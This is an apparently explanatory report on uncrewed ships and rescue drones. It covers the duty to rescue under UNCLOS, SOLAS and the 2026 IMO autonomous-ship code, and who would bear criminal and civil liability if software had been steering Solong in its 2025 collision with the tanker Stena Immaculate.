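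The June case is least useful as a guide to getting people aboard. The two aviators were fit military personnel in warm water and could help each other. In very cold water, people can lose the use of their hands within about ten minutes, after which they cannot climb a ladder. An unconscious person needs someone in the water to attach a line, or a device such as a net or submerged platform that scoops them up. International guidance on recovery advises keeping cold casualties as close to horizontal as possible while lifting them, because their blood pressure can collapse if they are lifted upright.

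A swimmer can reach the low deck of a small boat, while the side of a large cargo ship may rise ten metres above the water. But a Corsair can carry only 1,000 pounds (about 450 kilograms), which is four people at 100 kilograms each, including wet clothing and equipment. If it met an overloaded dinghy with 40 people in it, an operator would have to decide whom to take, with nobody on deck to keep order.

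The boat could not have done much for a badly injured aviator either. Stars and Stripes, an American newspaper for the armed forces, points out that robots are of limited use when someone is severely injured and no medic is present, and that some rescues need a large force to secure the area. In June, the boat may have been most useful as transport. It moved the aviators to a place where a crewed helicopter could pick them up, which limited the number of people within range of Iranian fire.

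A second rescue followed on 4 December 2026, when an American F-16 pilot ejected into rough water near Oman. According to PJ Media's *An F-16 Pilot Ejected Near Oman* (2026), an opinion piece that cites people familiar with the rescue, another Corsair reached the pilot, who climbed aboard. CENTCOM confirmed the recovery. The rough water made the approach harder than in the first rescue, and the pilot had no companion to help. Both rescues relied on survivors climbing aboard, and PJ Media rightly asks what would happen to an airman with a broken arm.

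Two successes are also too few to show that the method is reliable. A method that failed one time in three would still succeed twice in a row 44 per cent of the time. Nobody outside the military knows whether there were other attempts.

### Searching from the air

Dimosthenis Angelis, a doctoral student at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU), is developing a flying drone that takes off from a ship when someone falls overboard. The drone is meant to find the person, drop an inflatable life jacket that transmits its position, and guide a rescue boat there, but not to lift anyone.

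New Atlas' *Life-saving autonomous drone could find people who fall off ships* describes a prototype drone that is 2.4 metres across, weighs 24.8 kilograms and can carry another 20 kilograms. It has ordinary, infrared and thermal cameras, flies for around 30 minutes and can search up to one square kilometre. Its software uses the wind, the current and the time since the person fell overboard to estimate where they have drifted. It then plans a route that covers the most likely places first and avoids searching the same water twice. The drone also has a better view from the air than a rescue boat has near the surface, where waves hide a swimmer's head.

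Speed is essential because the search area grows with the square of the time since the fall. Suppose rescuers know exactly where the person fell, but their estimate of the drift may be wrong by up to half a knot in any direction. The person is then somewhere in a circle whose radius grows by half a nautical mile, or 0.93 kilometres, every hour.

| Time since the fall | Radius of the circle | Area to search |
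|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.15 km | 0.07 km² |
| 30 minutes | 0.46 km | 0.67 km² |
| 1 hour | 0.93 km | 2.7 km² |
| 2 hours | 1.85 km | 10.8 km² |

The circle reaches one square kilometre, the most the prototype can cover, after about 37 minutes. If the drone needs its full 30 minutes of flight to search that area, it has to take off within about seven minutes of the fall to be fairly sure of covering the whole circle. After two hours, the time the Apache crew spent waiting, the drone would need about 11 flights to cover the circle, so a beacon that narrows the search is very valuable.

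The calculation is also optimistic about the drone, because ships often learn late that somebody is missing. At 14 knots a ship travels 4.3 kilometres in ten minutes. If nobody knows when in those ten minutes the person fell, the search has to cover a strip that long, even without any drift.

DTU's tests over the Kattegat, the strait between Denmark and Sweden, used a human-shaped dummy in a heated vest. The results indicate the drone would find more than 80 per cent of people in distress, though New Atlas does not report the number of trials. A heated vest is fairly easy to detect, whereas a real person may show only a wet head. In the Gulf, where O'Shea puts the June water temperature at around 32°C, skin would also stand out much less from the sea in a thermal image.

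The team plans to include the life jacket in the finished version and is still working on how to land the drone on a moving deck. Some drones hover for up to five minutes, a sixth of the prototype's flight time, while they calculate how the deck is tilting. Angelis expects a new camera-based method to cut this to about three seconds. On a ship with nobody aboard, other equipment would also have to recharge the drone, load another jacket and check for damage.

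A flying drone and an uncrewed boat would work well together, because the drone is good at finding people and the boat can carry them. Neither can yet bring an unconscious person on deck, so that rescue would still require a crewed craft or automatic lifting gear.

### The duty and its exceptions

International law sets a merchant ship's duty to help strangers at sea, mainly through Article 98 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. Under the article, each flag state must require the masters of its ships to help anyone they find at sea in danger of being lost, and to go with all possible speed to the rescue of people in distress when they learn that help is needed.

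The rule is much older than the convention. Halog's *(No) Help in Sight*, a legal study from the German Aerospace Center, traces it to the nineteenth century. A 1910 treaty already required every master to help everybody in danger at sea, "even though an enemy".

Article 98 limits the duty to help in two ways. The master need not act where doing so would seriously endanger the ship, the crew or the passengers. The master must also go to the rescue only as far as can reasonably be expected. Halog gives the example of a ship several days away when other vessels are much closer. That ship might have to go if it were the only one available.

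Regulation 33 in chapter V of SOLAS places the duty to help people in distress directly on the master. The master of a ship in a position to help must go to them at full speed after receiving information from any source that they are in distress. A master who is unable to go, or considers it unreasonable or unnecessary in the circumstances, must record the reason in the ship's log and inform the rescue service. The duty ends when other ships chosen by the rescue service are responding, or when the master learns that nobody needs help any longer.

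These rules apply to the master of a ship but don't require the master to be on board. Scholars had to consider what would happen if an autonomous ship had no master at all, and Coito (2021), in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, begins the discussion of search and rescue with the definition of the master. The 2026 code removes most of this difficulty by requiring a human master for every ship it covers. Tsimplis, in *Designing Norms for Autonomous Ships*, addresses it differently, by treating the master's duty as a means by which states carry out their own responsibility to help. On that view, a state could not escape its responsibility by registering ships designed to have nobody who could perform the master's duty.

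The exception for danger also narrows when the ship carries no crew or passengers, because only danger to the ship itself can then excuse the master. Article 98 still allows that excuse, and it makes sense if the ship might sink before it could help. But an owner would find it hard to argue that some damage to an empty hull was a danger serious enough to justify letting people drown. An uncrewed ship may therefore have to attempt rescues that a prudent master would refuse with 20 crew aboard.

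The master of an uncrewed ship may never learn that someone nearby needs help. A radio distress call reaches the master as long as the link works, but a silent raft half a mile away will go unnoticed unless the cameras pick it up and the software classifies it as more than an obstacle. The master cannot respond to people who have not been detected, so an owner with poor cameras would face the duty to help less often. The general rule on keeping a proper lookout limits this perverse advantage, but only if somebody later finds out that the ship passed the raft.

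### What chapter 21 asks of a ship

Governments settled the main principle before they finished the International Maritime Organization (IMO) code. In June 2025, the IMO's safety committee decided that unmanned ships should be capable of assisting people in distress, according to Marine Link's *Autonomous Ships Must Have Search and Rescue Capabilities* (2025). Chapter 21 of the code applies this principle in less than a page.

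The ship and its remote operations centre should have a ship-specific plan and procedures that enable the master to help when the law requires it. People should be able to use the rescue equipment safely whether or not there is a crew. Survivors should have safe accommodation until the ship can deliver them to a place of safety. They should also get information, access to the arrangements made for them and a way to talk to the centre.

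On a crewed ship, sailors lower the ladder and explain what to do. On an uncrewed boat, survivors have to work the equipment, perhaps at night, injured and unable to read the instructions. A ramp that folds down when an operator presses a button, with lights and pictures to guide them, would suit them better than a lifeboat crane with a manual.

Sheltering survivors need not take many supplies. Ten people who each drink three litres of water a day would use 150 litres in five days, a trivial load for a cargo ship. A heated room, a toilet and a separate air supply are harder to provide on a ship designed without them. The room also has to be a safe distance from anything that could hurt people who do not know the ship. Under chapter 20, fire-extinguishing systems should give a warning on board before and during activation, which matters because some extinguishing gases suffocate people. Under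 chapter 24, there should be safeguards against starting machinery remotely while authorised people are working on it. Survivors would not be authorised to work on the machinery, so locking the engine room may protect them better.

The chapter leaves large gaps. It does not specify how many survivors a ship must accommodate, for how long, or in what weather it must be able to recover them. It also does not require ships to detect people in the water. The code's navigation chapter covers awareness of the surroundings only for safe navigation, and a person in the water does not endanger a container ship. Flag states would do well to include a detection test with a dummy and a small raft in the approval.

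The code's rule on rescue equipment covers equipment "provided on board", which an owner could read as meaning that a ship with none complies. A footnote makes this reading hard to defend, since it refers to the SOLAS regulation that requires ships to have plans and procedures for recovering people from the water. However, a flag state can agree to waive chapter 21, which would remove the code's recommendations but leave the duties under SOLAS and Article 98 in place. The code does not cover the Corsair because it does not apply to warships.

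### Is it enough to pass on the call?

The simplest way for an uncrewed ship to help is to relay the distress call, stay nearby and keep its cameras on the survivors. Whether this satisfies the law is disputed.

Halog reports that some scholars would accept a lower standard for unmanned ships, based on the wording in Article 98 about what one can reasonably expect. They argue that it is unreasonable to expect a rescue from a ship with nobody aboard to pull people out of the water or look after them. This fits the way the law already treats different kinds of ships. For example, nobody expects a tug to take in 500 ferry passengers.

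Halog disagrees, arguing that the duty includes preparation. A state must take all necessary and appropriate measures to meet its obligation, so a master must have made reasonable arrangements in advance. Otherwise an owner could escape the duty by building a ship that couldn't perform it. Ships can technically be fitted with boarding devices, emergency rooms, food and basic medical supplies, so the real objection is cost, which Halog does not think can outweigh lives. Halog also cites the draft of the 2026 code, whose provisions on equipment and accommodation would make little sense if relaying a signal were enough.

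The adopted text supports this last argument slightly better than the draft did. The draft listed equipment and accommodation under "expected performances", the more detailed level of the code, while the adopted text makes them functional requirements in their own right. Even so, a voluntary code from 2026 is only indirect evidence of what a 1982 treaty requires. It shows what governments now consider reasonable for large cargo ships, but it is much weaker evidence of what they consider reasonable for a five-metre survey boat.

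The preparation argument can also be taken too far. Every ship could carry more rescue equipment than it does, and the law has never required each one to be equipped like a hospital ship. It is more sensible to ask whether a particular vessel could have provided useful help at a cost proportionate to its size and voyage.

Rescuers have a practical reason to agree with Halog. The International Maritime Rescue Federation (IMRF) points out that in remote waters with few rescue vessels or aircraft, merchant ships are often the closest help available. It wants autonomous ships to still have a duty to respond, even with few or no crew. If they only had to stand by, each uncrewed ship that replaced a crewed one would leave one fewer ship required to help.

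The gap is more serious the farther away the nearest crewed ship is. Suppose people are in water at 8°C, an uncrewed cargo ship is six nautical miles away and the nearest crewed ship is 60. At 14 knots, the uncrewed ship arrives in about 26 minutes and the crewed one in about four and a quarter hours. According to figures DTU cites for its drone project, a person in water that cold survives for about 30 to 60 minutes without a life jacket and up to three hours with one. If the uncrewed ship only relays the call and waits, everyone in the water will probably die before the crewed ship arrives.

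If an uncrewed ship can release an inflatable raft upwind of people in the water, some may be able to climb in and survive until a crewed ship arrives. The ship needs no accommodation or medical staff to do this, and releasing a raft may be safer than bringing a 200-metre hull alongside swimmers. When a ship in open water cannot take people aboard safely, it seems that the duty to save life should require it at least to release a raft, relay the distress call and stay to shelter the raft from the waves.

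Relaying the call and standing by can satisfy the duty in other circumstances. If a lifeboat is ten minutes away and the survivors are already in a raft, a large uncrewed ship might only get in the way. SOLAS allows for this by letting the rescue service choose which ships should respond and release the others. But the master must decide case by case whether relaying and standing by is enough, and tell the rescue service. An owner who programmed the whole fleet never to do more than relay a signal would be making that decision in advance, without knowing the circumstances of each emergency.

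### Survivors aboard, master ashore

Paragraph 14.2.1.12 of the International Maritime Organization's code allows a ship's master to work from a remote operations centre only while no one is aboard. Once the ship carries any "crew or persons", the master must be on board. This creates a puzzle when an uncrewed ship rescues people, because its master is still in the remote centre when the first survivor comes aboard.

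Taken literally, the paragraph would put the ship in breach of the code for following chapter 21. The master could comply by leaving the survivors in the water, but that would violate binding law and cannot be the intended result. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, notes that the code acknowledges the need to conform to the Law of the Sea Convention. The duty to save life has to prevail over a voluntary staffing rule.

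The master also can't readily travel to the ship. Suppose it is 400 nautical miles from land and the nearest helicopter can fly out 200. Even if the ship heads straight for the coast at 14 knots, no helicopter can reach it for about 14 hours. When one arrives, it would usually make more sense to take the survivors off than to put a master aboard. The exception is a group too large for one flight. If there were 40 people aboard and the helicopter had room for ten, lowering a qualified master and a medic onto the ship could be the best use of the first flight.

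A better reading is that "persons on board" means people whose presence the owner planned, such as crew and technicians. The paragraph is among the rules on safe manning, which deal with the people needed to run a ship. Chapter 21 also provides a way for survivors to talk to the remote operations centre, which they would have less need of if the master were on board. The code's definitions offer weaker support, because they class people in distress as third parties, outside the ship's operations, but class maintenance workers on board the same way.

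Under Article IV of SOLAS, people who are aboard because the master had to carry shipwrecked persons do not count when deciding which of the convention's provisions apply to the ship. Without that rule, a cargo ship that saved 13 people could become a passenger ship, since the limit is 12 passengers. The article does not directly govern the voluntary code, but it would be strange for the code to count survivors when the convention it supplements does not. When governments write the binding version, they could remove the doubt by excluding people retrieved under chapter 21 from paragraph 14.2.1.12.

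This solves the legal problem, but the survivors are still alone on a ship whose master they can reach only through the data link. If the link fails, the ship may enter a fallback state and hold position, which might be safe for an empty ship but could be fatal for someone with internal bleeding. The software also cannot choose a new port without the master's approval.

The rescue plan should therefore include a second set of fallback states for when survivors are aboard. Before departure, the master could approve these states, in which the ship would head for the nearest suitable port or meeting point, broadcast that it is carrying survivors and slow down there for a rescue boat. The ship would also need a reliable way of detecting that people are aboard, such as a button in the shelter. If the survivors are too badly hurt to press it, a camera or a pressure sensor on the boarding ramp would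 have to detect them.

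## The Solong collision, and who answers when nobody is aboard

The law requires a master to help people in danger at sea and can punish one who endangers them. In February 2026 an English court sentenced Vladimir Motin, master of the container ship Solong, to six years in prison because a seaman on his ship had died in a collision that Motin did nothing to prevent. Motin was alone on the bridge, so it was clear whose conduct the jury had to judge. If software had been steering and someone ashore had been watching, at least seven people and organisations could have contributed to the same accident.

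### Thirty-seven minutes on a collision course

The 141-metre Solong was carrying containers from Grangemouth in Scotland to Rotterdam, with 14 people aboard. The American tanker Stena Immaculate had anchored off the Humber estuary the evening before the collision with about 220,000 barrels of jet fuel. The *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2025), from Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), outlines what happened. Motin took over Solong's watch at 07:00 UTC on 10 March 2025 as the only watchkeeper. Visibility in the area was patchy, between a quarter of a nautical mile and two miles, and neither ship had a dedicated lookout on its bridge. At 09:47 Solong ran into the tanker's side at about 16 knots. The fuel caught fire and both crews took to the lifeboats.

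MAIB investigates to prevent accidents and does not assign blame, so the fullest account of the watch comes from the courts. The tanker had been within range of Solong's radar since about 09:10, when it was 9.5 nautical miles away, directly on the ship's course. Able seaman Mark Pernia was on standby as a lookout, but Motin never called him to the bridge. Pernia was greasing equipment at the bow, under a cover that hid the view ahead, and died in the collision or the fire that followed.

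Motin told the jury that he had seen the tanker in good time but had tried and failed to steer around it. The trial judge in *R v Vladimir Motin* thought it more likely that he had never noticed the tanker (Baker, 2026).

| Time before impact | Distance | Motin's account | The judge's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 8 nautical miles | He identified the risk of collision | He had probably kept no proper lookout since about 09:00 |
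| About 12 minutes | 3 nautical miles | He watched the tanker by eye and decided to wait | Anyone watching carefully would have seen that it was at anchor |
| Just under 4 minutes | 1 nautical mile | He tried to switch off the autopilot but pressed the wrong button | There was one button for autopilot and one for manual steering, and he had used them for months |
| Just under 2 minutes | 0.5 nautical miles | He thought the steering had failed and carried on at full speed | He would have ordered an emergency stop |

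If visibility was no better than two miles, as MAIB reported, Solong's master could not have seen the tanker from three miles away. After the impact he did nothing for a full minute except pull back the throttle when he heard the engine overload. He said nothing to his crew that day about a steering fault. Some of the tanker's crew wondered at the time whether anyone was on Solong's bridge.

Motin had also left the watch alarm off. This device sounds if nobody on the bridge responds within a set time. The Maritime Executive's *Captain of Boxship Solong Convicted of Manslaughter for Deadly Allision* (2026) gives the interval as 30 minutes, but the IMO's standard allows at most 12. At a 12-minute setting, the alarm would have required a response about three times between the tanker's appearance on radar and the collision. The judge did not find that it would have prevented the accident. Pressing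 the button shows that somebody is awake, but not that they are looking ahead, and Motin was probably awake, since the chief engineer and the cook spent 20 to 30 minutes of that watch on the bridge with him.

The jury convicted Motin of gross negligence manslaughter on 2 February 2026 after about eight hours, and Baker, the judge, sentenced him three days later. Baker placed the offence at the top of the guideline's medium category, which would have meant seven years, and took off one year for Motin's good record and remorse. He gave the record less weight because Motin had routinely sailed without the watch alarm, knowing that SOLAS required it.

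The judge sentenced Motin on the basis that he had failed to look, which Motin denied, because the judge considered Motin's own account worse. On that account, Motin knowingly drove his ship into a tanker without sounding the alarm, which would show more disregard for life than failing to look. Baker said the alarm would surely have saved Pernia.

### One master at a time, and a record of the software

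The 2026 code makes one human master at a time responsible for an autonomous ship, so a court would first have to establish who was master at each point before an accident. A centre that hands over command therefore needs to record the minute of each handover.

Motin was both master and watchkeeper, and the jury convicted him for what he failed to do as watchkeeper. If the second officer had been on the bridge while Motin slept in his cabin, Motin would still have been responsible for the ship in the code's sense, but a prosecutor would have needed to show that Motin himself was at fault. The code does not change that requirement. It is voluntary, so ignoring it is not in itself an offence, although a court could treat the code as evidence of what a careful master or owner does.

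The code is more useful on evidence. Under paragraph 9.10, the logs should be detailed enough to reconstruct the ship's whole operation, including remote commands and automated decisions, and the flag state and accident investigators can obtain them on request. Solong's voyage recorder recorded sound from the bridge, but the court had to infer from Motin's later behaviour what he had been paying attention to. A log of software decisions could show when the radar first detected the tanker, how the software classified it and why no alert followed.

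The minimum storage period of 30 days is too short for some of this evidence. It should be long enough to preserve the record of the collision itself, since somebody will secure those logs within days. But proving that an owner or a software company knew about a recurring fault requires logs from earlier voyages. If the software had nearly hit an anchored ship in December, that log could legitimately have been deleted by March. Owners should keep a permanent record of every close approach and late alert. The code also gives victims' families and the owners of the other ship no right to see the logs, so they would have to ask a court to order disclosure.

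Under paragraph 10.5, the software should be auditable, and investigators should be able to trace it to the organisations that develop, deploy or operate it. These may be three different companies. In the harbour experiments with a vision-language model, changing a few sentences of the model's instructions could change which way a boat went, so a useful record would identify who last changed the settings as well as who wrote the program.

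### Forty seconds' notice

Suppose Solong is sailing with nobody aboard. Software is steering, and a remote operator in an operations centre is supervising it and two other ships. The master is also based at the centre but is asleep after a night on duty. A specialist company runs the centre for the shipowner. The radar detects the tanker at 9.5 nautical miles, but the software calculates that the tanker is moving slowly out of the way, a mistake Motin also claimed to have made. The software detects the error and alerts the operator 40 seconds before impact. Pernia is not there, so suppose the collision kills one of the tanker's 23 crew. One of them was up a mast changing a light during the real collision.

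At 16 knots, Solong covers about 330 metres in 40 seconds. Motin told police in one interview that an emergency stop would take 600 metres, which may have been too low. Even if that figure was right and the ship slowed evenly, an operator who took 20 seconds to react would only reduce its speed at impact to between 13 and 14 knots. A hard turn would probably not clear a 183-metre tanker lying almost square across the ship's path. The takeover studies indicate that 20 seconds would be quick for someone who had been watching another ship.

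An operator could still help by sounding the ship's whistle and radioing the tanker. Someone on the tanker with 20 seconds' warning might run 60 metres from the point of impact. Warning the crew would be the only decision in those 40 seconds that could plausibly save a life, but many operators would use the time trying to stop the ship.

### The master and the operator

To convict someone of gross negligence manslaughter in England, a jury must be sure that the defendant breached a duty of care to the victim, that a reasonable person would have foreseen a serious and obvious risk of death, that the breach caused the death, and that it was bad enough to be criminal. In a civil negligence claim, the claimant needs to show only that a lack of reasonable care probably caused the loss.

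The master did nothing wrong by sleeping, so a prosecutor would have to look for earlier decisions, such as approving a route straight through a known anchorage, accepting alert settings that left 40 seconds to act, or letting one operator watch three ships after a series of late alerts. Any of these could be negligent, but gross negligence would be hard to establish if the flag state had approved the arrangement. The family or the tanker's owners could sue the master personally on the same facts, but in practice they would sue the shipowner, who has insurance.

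The case against the operator depends mainly on what happened before the alert. If the operator was dealing with one of the other ships, as the job required, a prosecutor would have to show that the response in the last 40 seconds was grossly bad and that a competent response would have saved the victim. This would be nearly impossible to prove, except perhaps where the operator saw the danger and gave no warning. In civil cases, English courts also make allowances for people who must act in the "agony of the moment".

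The case would be quite different if the operator had muted the alerts or left the desk, which would resemble Motin's decision to sail without a watch alarm. As in Motin's case, though, the prosecutor would have difficulty proving causation. If the software raised no alert until the last 40 seconds, an operator watching a film might have caused no more harm than an attentive one. The prosecutor would need to show that the tanker was visible on the operator's screen much earlier and that a careful person would have noticed it.

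British shipping law has another gap. Section 58 of the Merchant Shipping Act 1995 makes it an offence for a master or seaman to endanger ships or lives through neglect of duty. The Act defines a master as a person with command or charge of a ship, which can include somebody ashore. It defines a seaman as someone who works on board, which excludes a remote operator. A master ashore might therefore commit this lesser offence by neglecting a duty, while an operator working alongside could not.

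The threshold may be lower elsewhere. A US federal statute, often called the seaman's manslaughter law, covers ships' officers, owners and inspectors, and some American courts have required only ordinary negligence. But the statute refers to duties "on such vessel", so a defence lawyer would argue that it does not cover a remote operator.

### The shipowner

Most of the money would have to come from the shipowner. Under an international convention of 1910, collision liability depends on fault. If one ship was at fault, its owner pays. If both were, the owners share the damage in proportion to their ships' fault, and if nobody was, each bears its own losses. An owner is liable for its crew's negligence, so liability was simple in the real Solong case, where the owners conceded that Motin had grossly failed in his duties.

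If software were steering, the shipowner might concede nothing. A program cannot be negligent in law, so the tanker's owners would have to show that a person or company had failed to take reasonable care in choosing, testing, updating or supervising it. The shipowner could reply that it had bought a certified system, installed every update and staffed the centre as the flag state required. A court might infer negligence simply because a ship in good order hit an anchored tanker. But if the shipowner could show that no reasonable test would have revealed the fault, the tanker's owners might recover nothing from the shipowner.

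In Britain, a company can be prosecuted and fined under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. It commits the offence if the way it organises its activities causes a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, and if its senior management played a substantial part in that breach. A prosecutor would need evidence that senior managers had set the number of ships per operator or the timing of the alerts, and that their decision fell far below what could reasonably be expected. An email rejecting a second operator because of the cost, after several late alerts, would be powerful evidence.

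Even an owner at fault can usually limit what it pays. The 1976 Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims sets a cap that depends on the ship's size. The caps are in special drawing rights (SDR), a unit of account worth about $1.36 at the end of 2025. At the current rates, a ship of Solong's 7,852 gross tons has two caps:

- death and injury: 3.02 million + (5,852 × 1,208) ≈ 10.1 million SDR
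- other claims: 1.51 million + (5,852 × 604) ≈ 5.0 million SDR.

The cap totals about $20 million, of which only about $7 million is set aside for the tanker, its cargo and all other property. It is based on the tonnage of the owner's ship, so the owner of a small ship that destroys a large one owes no more than the cap, however large the loss. Removing the accommodation reduces a ship's tonnage, so an owner who removes the crew may also lower their maximum liability.

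To break the cap, the tanker's owners had to prove that Solong's owners had personally caused the loss, either on purpose or recklessly and knowing that such loss would probably result. On 22 May 2026, the judge who had sentenced Motin rejected their attempt without a full trial. *MS "Solong" Schiffahrtsgesellschaft mbH & Co KG & Anor v Samskip Multimodal* (Baker, 2026) describes the right to limit as "virtually unbreakable", citing an interpretation that IMO member states adopted in 2021. Counsel had found only one English case in which anyone had broken the cap under the 1976 convention, and in that case the owner had arranged for the ship to be sunk. A master's misconduct, however bad, does not count against the owner under this test.

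The tanker's owners won one argument that could matter more for software than it did for Motin. Solong's owners said the claimants had to prove knowledge of a probable collision with this particular tanker, but the judge held that knowledge of a probable collision with another ship would be enough. He also accepted that the owner could lose the cap if its leadership recklessly kept on a master they knew was dangerous, knowing that a collision would probably result. The same reasoning should apply to a navigation program that the leadership knows is dangerous.

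There was no evidence that anyone senior knew how Motin ran his ship, and the judge saw no reason to assume that the crew's practices would have been reported ashore. An autonomous ship's logs would record how its software behaved even if nobody reported it. This would make a claimant's case easier to start but not necessarily to win. The people who direct the company, in this case probably two executives in Hamburg, must themselves have known, and logs they never read would not show that they did. The rule therefore gives executives an unfortunate reason not to ask for reports of near misses. A flag state could counter this by requiring a named director to sign a quarterly summary of near misses.

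### The company that runs the operations centre

The code lets a separate company, with its own safety management system and certificates, manage one or more remote operations centres. A prosecutor could charge this company with corporate manslaughter on the same basis as the owner, and would probably look first at its staffing. In a civil claim, the tanker's owners would have to prove that the company had trained its operators badly, given them too many ships or ignored faults in the centre's equipment.

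English law does not normally make a business answer for the negligence of an independent contractor. The shipowner might therefore argue that the centre alone was liable for the operator's mistakes. If a court accepted this, the centre might also lose the benefit of the liability cap, which protects a ship's owner, charterer, manager and operator, and anyone for whom the shipowner is responsible. In 2021 the Court of Appeal held that working the machinery of an unmanned barge did not by itself make a company the barge's "operator" for this purpose. A remote operations centre does more, since it navigates the ship, but a court might still not treat it as the ship's operator.

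The centre and the shipowner can agree by contract which of them will pay, but they cannot take away a victim's right to sue either of them. Under paragraph 5.7.2 of the code, the company responsible for the ship should record how it divides tasks with the centre, and a claimant would ask for that record first.

### The software maker

Anyone suing the software maker for ordinary negligence would have to prove that the company designed or tested the program carelessly, which is hard for outsiders to do. Prosecutors seeking a corporate manslaughter conviction would have to prove much more, for example that senior managers knew the program misjudged anchored ships and kept selling it without a warning or a correction.

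The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for people harmed by a defective product to sue its maker, and it expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Claimants do not have to prove that the maker was careless. They must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and that the defect caused the harm. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely and the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult.

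The maker could argue in its defence that existing scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Showing that the defect arose after the sale would not protect the maker if the defect came from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Another company that substantially modified the program outside the maker's control could become liable in the maker's place.

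In the Solong example, the directive could help the dead seafarer's family but not the tanker's owners. It covers death, injury and damage to private property, and excludes claims by companies and damage to property used only for professional purposes. Unlike the limitation convention, it sets no cap. The family would first have to persuade a court that the law of an EU country governed the claim, which could mean a long dispute when a German-owned, Portuguese-registered ship has hit an American tanker off England. British product liability law dates from 1987 and is much less clear on whether it covers software sold on its own.

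### The certifier and the flag state

A classification society that approved the software would be difficult to hold liable for the damaged tanker. In 1995 the House of Lords held that a society owed no duty of care to the owners of cargo lost in a ship that its surveyor had allowed to sail. A bereaved family would have a better chance, because in 1998 the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a light aircraft owed a duty to a passenger injured in it. The family would still have to prove that a competent reviewer would have found the fault, perhaps by testing the software against an anchored ship. A criminal case would be harder still, since the 2007 Act excludes most duties connected with statutory inspections.

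Portugal, Solong's flag state, would probably pay nothing, because English courts do not usually hear claims against a foreign government over how it regulates. Another government could complain that Portugal had failed in its duty under the Law of the Sea Convention to exercise effective control over its ships. The complaining government would have to show a real failure of supervision, for example that officials had issued the certificate without reviewing the tests. Even if it succeeded, Portugal might not have to compensate anyone.

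This weak position matters because the code leaves so much to the flag state's judgement, and the companies can then rely on the flag state's approval in their defence.

### What the IMO has decided about liability

The IMO has adopted no liability rules for autonomous ships. Its Legal Committee deals with liability separately from the safety committee that wrote the code. gCaptain lists the master's legal role among the main questions left open by the IMO's earlier review of its treaties. BIMCO (2025) reports that in 2025 a joint working group of the safety, legal and facilitation committees completed its work and the Legal Committee revised its plan.

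The committee last met from 13 to 17 April 2026. It adopted another revised plan but refused to set up a working group for its next session, according to the *LEG 113 Meeting Summary* by LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry. Members thought a working group would be premature until the safety committee had made progress on the code. One delegation stressed that autonomous ships must not weaken the legal link between a ship and its flag state. The safety committee adopted the code a month later, so its progress is no longer a reason to wait. If the legal work does not speed up, the binding code planned for 2030 could arrive without any agreement on who pays.

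### A named master or strict liability

Supporters of the code's approach want one named person to answer for each ship. Coastguards and the crews of other ships need to know who can give orders. A person who may face prosecution has a strong reason to refuse to sail with a faulty radar, whereas seven organisations that share responsibility may each assume another has checked it. The Solong trial was quick for such a case, with a verdict less than 11 months after the collision, partly because there was only one person to try.

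The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) described the danger of this approach in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human in a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and its makers, despite having had little control over what happened. An operator with 40 seconds' notice of a collision would fit this description well.

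A fatal road accident shows how blame can fall on the person supervising an automated system. In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver had been looking at a phone, and American investigators concluded that an attentive person would probably have avoided the crash. The case is therefore a better example of a company giving a person a job that people are known to do badly than of a person who could not have acted in time.

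British investigators have similar doubts about watchkeeping at sea. Marina Civil's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist* reports that MAIB, in its annual report for 2024, wrote that "humans do not make good monitors" and are often reluctant to use the alerts that would warn them of trouble. MAIB mentions the Solong collision among the accidents that raise these doubts. If people are poor monitors, the case for punishing remote operators who lose concentration is weaker, but there is also more reason to use software. Motin had 37 minutes to act. A working collision alarm that he could not switch off might have saved Pernia.

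Critics of the named master often prefer strict liability, under which the owner or maker pays for the harm without proof of fault. Shipping already uses it for pollution under the 1992 oil conventions, which make a tanker's owner pay for most oil spills up to a limit, regardless of fault. The HNS Convention's *Incident in the United Kingdom* (2025) points out that the international oil fund would not have covered a spill of Stena Immaculate's jet fuel, because jet fuel is not a persistent oil. A separate convention on hazardous cargoes would cover such fuel. LISCR reports that it should enter into force in November 2027, after Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden ratified its protocol together in April 2026.

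British road law offers a closer model. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay the victim, then lets it recover the money from whoever was responsible. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, and requires the car to allow enough time for a handover. Under those principles, an operator with 40 seconds to save a ship would have a defence, and the tanker's owners would not have to prove that a program was badly written.

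Defenders of the named master reply that strict liability pays for accidents without preventing them, because an insured company may treat them as a cost and its executives need not fear prison. This reply is stronger at sea than on the road because shipowners' liability is capped. Unless governments also raised the cap, strict liability would make it easier to claim against a ship like Solong, but claimants would still share the same $20 million. Making software companies strictly liable for everything would avoid the cap, but some would stop selling to shipowners, and the rest would charge for risks that depend largely on how the owner staffs its centre.

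The better solution is to separate compensation from punishment. When software is steering, the shipowner should pay for a collision even if nobody proves it was at fault, less any share for which the other ship was to blame. It should then recover what it can from the software maker or the operations centre. The owner chooses the system and profits from it, already carries insurance, and is much easier for a victim to find than the author of a software update. Prosecutors should still have to prove personal fault, and should look at what each person had the time and power to do.

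The master would remain responsible under this arrangement, but mainly for decisions made before the emergency, such as how many ships an operator may watch, how early the alerts must come and whether the ship sails. SOLAS protects a master who refuses on safety grounds, and the code preserves that authority. An owner who overrules such a refusal, or who replaces masters until one agrees, ought to answer for the result. The code requires logs of what the ship did, but these need not include a master's objection made by telephone, so masters ashore would be wise to put their objections in writing.
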